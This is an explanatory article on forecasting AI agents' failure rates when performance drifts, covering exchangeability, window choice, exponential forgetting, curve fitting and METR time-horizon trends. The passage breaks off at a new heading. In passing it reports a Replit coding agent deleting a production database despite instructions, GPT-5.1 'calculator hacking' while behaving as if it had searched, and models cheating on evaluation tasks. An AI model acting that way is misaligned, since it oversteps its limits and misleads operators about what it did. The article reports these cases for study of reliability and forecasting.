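# Predicting a System's Future Performance from Its Recent Trials When Performance Changes

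## What it means to forecast a system from its past trials

Forecasting a system from its past trials means using a record of its earlier attempts to estimate how often it will fail or how well it will score. The forecaster needs a reason to think the future system will resemble the one in the record, or some account of how it will differ. Operators of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as editing code or making purchases, face this problem whenever they decide how much work to give the agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents failed after internal assessments had rated them capable, including a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

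Suppose a company uses an agent to process refund requests. Over eight weeks the agent handled 800 requests, 100 a week, and a reviewer marked 40 of them as failures and the rest as successes. The manager must predict how many of next month's 400 requests will fail. The failure rate so far is 5%, and 5% of 400 is 20, so she might simply answer 20.

Each request here is a trial, one recorded attempt with an outcome. The 800 outcomes in time order are the trial history. The forecast target is the quantity the manager has to predict. Here it is the failure rate over the next 400 requests, but it could also be the chance that the next request fails. The forecast distance is how far the target lies beyond the last recorded trial.

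Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) state the problem in general terms in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. They write H for everything known up to time t: the tasks, systems and users involved, and the earlier outputs and results. They write V for validity, a measure of how correct, safe or otherwise good an outcome is. The forecaster wants the probability of V at time t + h, given H. For example, a forecaster might ask how likely a self-driving car is to continue succeeding after five successful trips. They call h, the forecast distance, the "prediction horizon". This is easy to confuse with an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

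On this account, the forecaster predicts a system's validity, such as whether a car will arrive, and doesn't need to predict its behaviour, such as each turn of the wheel. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor from a given family can achieve, so the same car can be unpredictable to someone who knows only its average success rate and quite predictable to someone who also knows the weather. They give the example of six imaginary cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, while two fail in no pattern that a simple model could capture. Predictability is also separate from quality, since a car that never arrives is perfectly predictable.

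### When a plain average is enough

The answer of 20 is sound if the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) states that the joint probability of the outcomes must stay the same under any permutation. For example, three successes followed by a failure must be as probable as a failure followed by three successes. Exchangeable trials need not be independent. If these trials were independent, the manager could learn nothing about the 801st from the first 800.

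The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as though someone had drawn a failure rate θ from some distribution F and then tossed a coin with that bias again and again. The probability of one particular sequence of n trials with S failures is

∫ θ^S (1 − θ)^(n − S) dF(θ)

and the order of the outcomes appears nowhere in it. Only the count matters. As trials accumulate, the observed share of failures converges to θ, and under mild conditions the forecaster's beliefs tighten around that share. For the refund agent the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Some uncertainty would remain even if the manager knew θ exactly: at a true rate of 5%, the failures in 400 requests would usually number between 11 and 29.

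Whether the trials are exchangeable is a judgement. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti used the word to describe what the forecaster knows, not a physical property of the sequence. The manager may reasonably treat her trials as exchangeable on Monday and stop on Tuesday, when she hears that the vendor replaced the underlying model after week six. The judgement can also be partial. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes that people who expect the future to resemble the past usually expect this only of the part that known characteristics don't explain. If foreign-currency refunds fail more often than domestic ones, the manager can treat trials as exchangeable within each kind without pooling the two.

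The four invented histories below show the problem with treating trials as exchangeable when performance changes. Each has 40 failures in 800 trials, so anyone who judges the trials exchangeable must give all four the same forecast.

| History | Failures per 100 trials, weeks 1 to 8 | Overall rate | Rate in week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Drift | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 5% | 10% |
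| Break | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 14, 14 | 5% | 14% |
| Seasonal | 2, 2, 2, 14, 2, 2, 2, 14 | 5% | 14% |

Non-stationarity is change over time in the probabilities that produce the outcomes. Drift is gradual, as when a failure rate rises slightly each week. A break is sudden, such as a jump after an update. Seasonal change repeats on a schedule, as when month-end requests are harder than the rest. The break and seasonal rows contain the same eight numbers in a different order, but their forecasts for next month differ: about 56 failures if the new level holds after the break, and about 20 if the monthly pattern repeats.

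*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) points out that correct forecasts of an exchangeable sequence form a martingale, which means that the best guess of next week's forecast is this week's forecast. In the drift row, the running average rises every week, from 2% in week two to 5% in week eight. Six upward revisions in a row could be luck, but they give the manager reason to suspect that the order is informative. According to the same paper, exchangeability is typically absent in adaptive settings, where the process responds to what has already happened, and a stable average in such settings need not reveal the underlying process.

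### What makes the rate move

The most obvious reason performance changes is that someone alters the system. A vendor might replace the model, or the operator might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). These changes tend to produce breaks, though a vendor that moves customers to a new model in batches could produce something closer to drift.

An agent's failure rate can change when its inputs change, even if the agent stays the same. The size of the change depends on how failures are spread across tasks, which the overall rate does not show. Suppose one agent fails on every foreign-currency refund, which make up 5% of requests, and on nothing else, while another fails 5% of the time on every kind of request. If foreign-currency refunds double to 10% of requests, the first agent's failure rate doubles too, while the second's stays the same.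 Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes the two agents. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over several runs. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.81. Repeated runs are necessary because a single trial per task cannot distinguish a fixed weakness from bad luck, and chance often affects real agents' results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent that operates a computer solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten, so its outcome varied between attempts on about 42% of tasks.

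A system's surroundings can also change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and checked the forecasts after release. They say that new third-party tools, world events and seasonal patterns of use, among other things, make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. The grader, the person or program that marks each outcome, can change as well, which moves the recorded rate even if the agent performs exactly as before. Williams and colleagues had to recompute some older GPT-5 results for this reason. They also found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's life than between successive models. They caution that prompt updates and other adjustments confound this comparison, but it is still a reason not to treat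 the period between two model releases as stationary.

Finally, a system's own actions can alter its later results. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call this active non-stationarity, as opposed to the passive kind that comes from outside, and call the mixture hybrid. Their toy example is a robot that can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits by a small factor. Suppose the loss is 2% per run. By day thirteen a robot that always runs earns about 7.85, less than walking would have earned on unworn motors. Yet running still beats walking on any given day, so a method that blames the decline on outside causes will recommend running for ever. The runner's trial history is also a bad basis for predicting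 a robot that walks, since the wear in the record came from running. A refund agent could do something similar if its careless decisions led customers to send in more complicated complaints. (Strategic gaming, in which a system or its developer makes the record look better than performance in use, is a separate problem.)

Chandak and colleagues note that an informative forecast may be impossible if the changes are arbitrary, even when all of them come from outside. They therefore assume that performance changes but the way it changes stays fixed. Any forecast of a changing system relies on some assumption of this type, such as a constant rate for a plain average or a constant slope for a trend line.

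### The forecast to beat

The persistence forecast is that the next rate will equal the last measured rate. It needs no model and no extra work, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it predicts better. Based on week eight alone, the manager's forecast is 5% for the steady history, 10% for drift and 14% for the break, where it is right as long as the new level holds. For the seasonal history it is also 14%, which is far too high for the month as a whole. If she had measured over the last four weeks, she would have got 5%, which is correct. After the break, however, the four-week measurement would have given 8%, which is too low if the new level holds. A one-week measurement is also imprecise, since a 10% rate over 100 trials has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Choosing how much of the past to use is therefore a separate problem.

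Persistence can be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues tested it against a method that takes far more computation, in which they replayed the openings of real conversations to GPT-5.4 before its release and counted how often its replies misbehaved. Persistence assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the preceding model. The replay method did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was not lower (p = 0.66). It won 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Persistence works well when little changes, but the forecaster does not know beforehand which categories will change little.

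### How to score a forecast

Suppose the drift history is the true one and 48 of next month's 400 requests fail, a rate of 12%. The manager could have forecast 5% from the overall average or 10% from persistence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. Under the 5% forecast, each failure scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and each success scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The average over 48 failures and 352 successes is 0.1105. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so each failure scores 3.00 and each success scores 0.05. The symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. Lower values are better for all three measures.

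| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (average) | 0.1105 | 0.405 | 2.4 |
| 10% (persistence) | 0.1060 | 0.369 | 1.2 |
| 12% (perfect hindsight) | 0.1056 | 0.367 | 1.0 |

Even with hindsight, the manager could not get a Brier or log score of zero, because she would still not know which requests will fail. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which the best possible forecaster still gets a Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of about 0.61. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's. The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

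Even large relative errors in forecasts of rare failures barely change the Brier score. A forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 when the true rate is 40 per 100,000 is wrong by a factor of twenty, but it scores only about 0.00000014 worse than a perfect forecast. Williams and colleagues care about errors of that kind, so they report multiplicative error in most of their comparisons. They use the log score for their formal tests because it suits statistical testing better, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and then sees one failure. They avoid this by estimating a rate from K events in N trials as (K + ½)/(N + 1), known as Jeffreys smoothing. For an agent with no failures in 800 trials, this gives a forecast of about 0.06%.

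Scores can also measure how much a system's own record improves a forecast. Zhou and colleagues report such a comparison for AI agents that competed on navigation tasks. Predicting every result from the success rate of all agents together gave a Brier score of 0.248, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and a model that also used the features of each task lowered it to 0.148. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was acting. None of these methods used the order of the trials, so the comparison cannot show how accurate they would be under drift.

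### Predicting a system or its successor

The manager has 800 trials of one agent, but a developer who wants to know how a model will behave before releasing it has no trials of that model in use, only the histories of its predecessors. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a different kind of prediction, about systems that may not exist yet. The best-known example is the scaling law, a fitted relation between a model's error and its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

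In this setting each earlier model counts as something like a single data point, however many conversations it has had. For one of their baselines, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating test results to rates in real use, separately for each category of disallowed content. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate each line's two parameters. Assuming that a new model will keep its predecessor's rate can also produce errors of very different sizes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the rate of self-harm content hardly moved, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies, while extremist content went from 0.1 to 2.0, roughly an eighteenfold rise. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so the 0.1 can rest on no more than a case or two. A new model can also have faults that its predecessors lacked, which the predecessors' rates cannot predict. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced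 a habit that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

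## How much of the past to use when performance drifts

The manager of the refund agent gets a noisy forecast if she uses only the last week of trials, but a forecast from all eight weeks may be out of date. The best length for her window, the stretch of recent trials she uses, depends on how fast performance drifts.

### The best window for a known rate of drift

Suppose the trials are independent and the forecaster averages the last r outcomes. If the success probability is p, the average has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/r). This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(2√r). Suppose also that p moves by at most D from one trial to the next. The success probability k trials ago then differs from the current one by at most kD, so the average over the window is off by at most D(r − 1)/2, or about Dr/2. Adding the sampling error to the drift error gives

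B(r) = 1/(2√r) + Dr/2

A longer window lowers the sampling error and raises the drift error. The sum is smallest where its derivative, D/2 − 1/(4r^(3/2)), equals zero, which gives

r = (2D)^(−2/3) and B = ¾(2D)^(1/3)

If D is 0.001, the success rate can move by ten percentage points in 100 trials. The best window is then about 63 trials, which gives a bound of about 0.09. Using 500 trials would raise the bound to about 0.27, nearly all of it from drift.

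| Drift per trial (D) | Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 (best) | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| 0.0001 | 63 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| 0.0001 | 292 (best) | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.047 |

The error shrinks only as the cube root of D, so drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error and a thousand times slower to cut it to a tenth. A longer record doesn't help, because trials from before the best window add more drift error than they remove in noise. No method can do much better in the worst case. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, cites a lower bound from earlier work with Eli Upfal showing that, for any method, some drifting sequence produces an expected error of the same order as the best window's.

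The manager can use a slightly better formula because failures are rare, and rare outcomes vary less. The best window is (s/D)^(2/3), where s = √(p(1 − p)). In the drift history, the failure rate ends at about 10%, so s is 0.3, and it has been rising by two points per 100 trials, so D is 0.0002. The best window is therefore about 131 trials, close to the single week that the persistence forecast uses. This window is best for estimating the current failure rate, but she wants next month's. Her next 400 requests are on average about 200 trials ahead, which can add another four percentage points of error whatever window she picks, and only extrapolating the trend could remove that error.

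### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

The manager does not know D, and she can't measure it directly because the agent handles only one request at each moment, which either fails or succeeds. A failure at trial 500 and a success at trial 501 are compatible with a constant failure rate, but also with a rate that fell from 90% to 10% in between. She would need many trials at each moment to tell the difference. She could pool each week's trials, but only by assuming that the rate is constant within a week.

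*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method for choosing a window of recent trials without estimating the drift. The algorithm starts with r = 1 and compares the average over the last r trials with the average over the last 2r. If the averages differ by no more than sampling noise would explain, it doubles r and compares again. It stops when they differ by more and returns the shorter window, or continues until it runs out of trials.

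This works because the forecaster only needs to know whether a longer window would be better. Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by a known amount. It raises the drift error by at most the gap between the true averages over the two windows, and she can estimate that gap because each average covers at least r trials.

The table below applies a simplified version to two of the refund histories. This version starts from one week and allows a gap of two standard errors. Gaps and allowances are in percentage points.

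| Windows compared | Drift history: failure rates | Gap | Allowed | Break history: failure rates | Gap | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 trials | 10%, 9% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14%, 14% | 0 | 4.9 |
| 200 and 400 trials | 9%, 7.25% | 1.75 | 2.6 | 14%, 8% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 400 and 800 trials | 7.25%, 5% | 2.25 | 1.5 | – | – | – |

After the break, the rule stops at 200 trials and gives the correct current rate of 14%. Under drift, it continues to 400 trials and gives 7.25%, which is closer to the current rate than the overall average of 5% but worse than persistence. Gradual change is harder to detect because each doubling adds trials only slightly different from those already in the window.

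Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with a probability the user sets in advance, the algorithm's error is at most a constant multiple of the best bound that any window could achieve, apart from a small extra term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length. The guarantee holds for any amount of drift, as long as the trials are independent. If there is no drift, the algorithm does almost as well as a plain average of the whole record.

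The threshold in the proof is large, though, at four times a cautious estimate of the noise. At 200 trials, four times even the sampling error alone, 1/(2√r), is 14 percentage points, so the original algorithm would accept the six-point gap in the break history and keep extending its window past the break. With only 800 trials, the manager would do better with a tighter threshold, but the proof would no longer apply.

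The difficulty comes partly from this noise estimate, which assumes the worst case. Mazzetto (2024) instead estimates the noise from the data, which helps most when there are many categories of outcome and a few are very common. Suppose the reviewer sorts the 5% of trials that fail evenly into 40 types. With 800 trials, and ignoring constants, the worst-case estimate of the error across all categories is about 0.23, while Mazzetto's is about 0.08. His algorithm also doesn't require a list of categories in advance, so it can handle a new type of failure when one appears.

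### Exponential forgetting

A window counts every trial inside it equally and ignores everything older. Exponential forgetting gives each trial slightly less weight than the one after it. After each trial, the forecaster replaces her estimate q with (1 − β)q + βx, where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and β is a small number called the learning rate. The trial k steps before the latest one then has weight β(1 − β)^k. She needs to store only q between trials, whereas with a window she must store every outcome inside it.

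Under steady drift, exponential forgetting with a learning rate of β has the same sampling error and the same drift error as a window of (2 − β)/β trials, so β = 1/32 matches the 63-trial window above. The two methods differ after a break. Twenty trials later, the new level has 47% of the weight under exponential forgetting but only 32% in the window. After 63 trials, the window contains nothing from before the break, while exponential forgetting still gives 14% of its weight to the old level.

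Someone still has to choose β, and no fixed value keeps the estimate both steady in quiet periods and quick to adjust after a change. Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, compares exponential forgetting with a method that keeps a short queue of recent counts for each kind of event. The queue adapts faster to large changes but gives noisier estimates. Madani's hybrid of the two gives each event its own learning rate, which can rise as well as fall, and uses the queue to help the estimate catch up after a change. It did well on a range of data, including artificial sequences, natural-language text and commands typed by Unix users. Madani aims for rough estimates, for example within a factor of two, and prefers a method that gets close after 10 occurrences of an event to a more precise one that needs 100. Even 10 occurrences can take a long time to collect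 for a rare failure, about 10,000 trials if the rate is one in 1,000.

All these methods assume that a trial stays informative for long enough to be useful. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call this property information durability and describe a case where it is almost absent. A player chooses between two coins on each turn, and each head pays a dollar. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chance, and someone replaces it with probability 0.99 after every toss. Tossing the second coin shows which kind it is, but it will almost certainly be replaced before the next toss, so no window would help. The best player always tosses the first coin and averages 99 cents a turn. Thompson sampling, a popular method that keeps trying options it is unsure about, averages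 at most 75 cents. Liu and colleagues note that versions with sliding windows or discounting also waste tosses on the second coin, because they improve the estimate of the present without accounting for how soon it will be out of date.

### Where to start a trend: METR's time horizons

The same choice arises when a forecaster fits a trend, because the trend's slope may have changed. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives each model a suite of tasks, mostly in software, with a measured or estimated human completion time for each. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

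In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the trend line began. The last column below applies each growth rate to the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the highest in the January table.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | 5.3 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
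| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

A forecaster could apply the nested-window idea here by checking whether the longer record agrees with the shorter one. On the old tasks it did, because the interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the full-record figure of 196. On the new tasks the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes that figure. This test is rough because the intervals describe uncertainty about the choice of tasks and the two suites share most of their tasks. Still, changing the tasks reversed the answer. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The three models from before 2023 kept their old measurements, so the longest trend also mixes two suites.

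Shortening the window further gives implausible results. In February 2026 the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* fitted only the last six months and got a doubling time of 45.5 days, which would mean about 260-fold growth a year. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. It gives the example of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), whose intervals overlap substantially even though the later model was obviously more capable.

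The choice of window affected a public forecast in January 2026, when Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She suspected that growth had become faster, but moved only slightly towards the short-window estimate, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. It may also be impossible to score her forecast properly, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons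 of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### The March correction and the disputed break

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. Its fitting procedure had used regularization, which penalized steep curves and made every model's curve too flat. METR (2026) explained later that month that this tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The effect on the trend was probably small. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and a doubling time of 89 days implies nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and Opus 4.5, so the correction alone would lengthen that doubling time by only a few days.

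Other choices change the newest horizons more. Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 7.2 if METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Its horizon also falls, to 9 hours, if all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes are changed to successes, even though this only improves its record. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. The horizons also depend on how METR scores runs in which a model cheated. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling choices. Errors in the newest horizons most distort a trend that starts in 2024, since it has few other models to balance them.

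Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reran the calculation with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026). Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope and that the analysis could not test.

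The apparent speed-up in 2024 may also come partly from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60, so the frontier crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025. That could make growth since 2024 look faster than the underlying improvement, but it cannot explain the later pace, because later horizons are well above that range. By Lee's figures, the longest horizon rose from 3 hours in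 August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months.

Other evidence puts a break in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the choice of comparison period explains some of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

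The date and shape of this break depend on which models the record includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, grants that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. It argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. A forecast that assumes a single jump would continue at the old rate from a higher level, whereas one that assumes a faster rate would rise further above the old trend every month.

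## Fitting a curve to past trials and extending it

An average of past failure rates can't be higher than the highest of them, so a window or exponential forgetting always lags behind a steadily rising rate. Suppose the refund agent's record over eight weeks is 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 16 failures per 100 trials. The overall average forecasts 8.5% for week 9, and persistence forecasts 16%. Both methods give the same forecasts for week 12. If the manager thinks the rise will continue, she has to fit a curve to the record and extend it.

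### The straight line and its weights

The simplest curve is a straight line, with a rate of a + bt in week t. Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the weekly rates y. The slope is

b = Σ(t − 4.5)(y − 8.5) / Σ(t − 4.5)² = 70/42 ≈ 1.67

The line passes through the average, 8.5%, at the midpoint of the record and rises by 1.67 percentage points a week. It reaches 16% in week 9 and 21% in week 12. If the true rate were constant at 8.5%, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.43, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

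The same method can fit curves. The forecaster chooses some functions of time, called basis functions, and multiplies each by a coefficient. Let row t of a matrix Φ hold the values of those functions in week t, and let Y hold the weekly rates. The least-squares coefficients and the forecast for week 9 are

w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY and forecast = φ(9)w

where φ(9) is the row of basis values for week 9. The functions t and 1 give the straight line, adding t² gives a quadratic, and sines and cosines of various frequencies make up a Fourier basis. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, used this formula inside a learning algorithm to forecast how well a decision rule would perform in later episodes.

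The forecast is a weighted sum of the past rates, and the weights depend only on the dates and the basis.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 trials | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Weight in the average | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Weight in the line's forecast for week 9 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
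| Weight in the line's forecast for week 12 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The oldest weeks have negative weights. Four more failures in week 1 would lower the forecast for week 9 by one point, because they would make the rise less steep. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method with only positive weights cannot follow a trend.

If every weekly rate has the same variance, the variance of the forecast is that variance times the sum of the squared weights. The sum is 0.125 for the average and 0.61 for the line's forecast of week 9, about five times as much. The extra variance is acceptable in this case because it raises the standard error from about 1 point to 2.2, while the average is 7.5 points below the line. If the rate were constant, the line's forecast would still be unbiased but would have a higher variance than the average. Persistence puts a weight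 of 1 on the last week, so its sum is 1 and its variance is higher than the line's for week 9. For week 12, the line's sum grows to 1.46, and persistence has the lower variance.

### Similar fits with different futures

A straight line fitted to rising failure rates eventually rises above 100%. To avoid this, the manager can fit the line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. This gives a logistic curve, which assumes that the odds of failure grow by the same factor every week. On this record the factor is 1.24, and least squares gives 18% for week 9 and 30% for week 12. Least squares treats every week's log-odds as equally precise, and it can't be used if a week has no failures, because the log-odds are then infinite. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic curve, avoids both problems and gives about 19% and 31%.

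A power law makes the failure rate proportional to t, the agent's time in service, raised to some power. For this record the best power is about 0.65, so each doubling of t multiplies the failure rate by about 1.6. The rise therefore slows as the record gets longer. The best power also depends on when t starts. If the agent had run for a year before the record began, the best power for the same rates would be very different.

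The table below compares six curves. The typical miss is the root mean square gap between the curve and the eight weekly rates, in percentage points.

| Curve | Typical miss | Week 9 | Week 12 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump after week 5 | 1.9 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Power law | 1.6 | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Straight line | 1.1 | 16% | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 25% | 0.8 | 16.5% | 21% | 25% |
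| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 0.5 | 18% | 30% | 71% |
| Quadratic | 0.3 | 19% | 33% | 87% |

With 100 trials a week, chance gives each weekly rate a standard error of 2 to 4 percentage points. All six curves fit the record more closely than the true curve usually would, so the manager can't rule any of them out by fit. Their predictions differ by up to 6 percentage points for week 9 and up to 74 for week 20.

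A perfect fit can give an even worse forecast. Suppose the manager uses sines and cosines that repeat every eight weeks, adding faster ones until the curve passes through every point. Because the curve repeats, its forecast for week 9 is 4%, the rate in week 1. A longer period would give a different forecast, and she can't tell from eight weeks of data which period to use.

She can learn a little more by hiding the last two weeks and forecasting them from the first six. For week 8, persistence gives 10%, the line 12%, the logistic curve 14% and the quadratic 15%, all below the actual 16%. The steeper curves come closer, but week 8 is only one test and has a standard error of almost 4 points. Knowing why the rate is rising would help her more. The ceiling of 25% is sensible if all the failures come from one kind of request that can never make up more than a quarter of the total, but not if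 the agent is slowly losing access to a database it needs for every refund.

### Growth that will stop at an unknown level

The two logistic curves in the table differ only in their ceilings. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data say so little about the ceiling. A logistic curve follows the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Early data therefore pin down k but not L. After the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, the position reverses.

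Noise makes this worse, but removing it would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Nobody could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with infinitely many perfect measurements below that point. Assuming a logistic curve does produce an estimate of the ceiling, but much of the estimate's precision comes from that assumption. Sandberg and colleagues found that failed logistic forecasts tend to put the inflection point close to the present. A July 2020 study predicted that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million, but the count had passed ten times that number by September 2021.

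The same thing seems to have happened with METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which implied that growth was already slowing. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge et al. acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The comparison favours the logistic curve because it was fitted to the horizons themselves, while METR's exponential was fitted to their logarithms.

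A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The longest horizon was still only about 3 hours in August 2025, after the inflection point, so the ceiling would be below about 6 hours. Within weeks of the preprint, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, although the low end of its wide interval was just below that ceiling. It later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's enlarged task suite makes the comparison inexact, but the plateau did not arrive when the curve predicted. Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own, but it shows that logistic forecasts are fragile too. They also fitted a model that multiplies one logistic curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. In that model, the inflection point for reasoning is 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the single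 curve's.

Curves without a ceiling are also hard to tell apart. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. A straight line fit poorly, explaining only 46% of the variation, while an exponential explained 87% and a hyperbola 82%. The exponential and the hyperbola fit similarly well, but the exponential keeps doubling at a constant pace, whereas the hyperbola becomes infinite on a particular date. That date changed a lot when the researchers refitted the hyperbola to resampled data, which was one of their reasons for preferring the exponential.

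### Borrowing from other records

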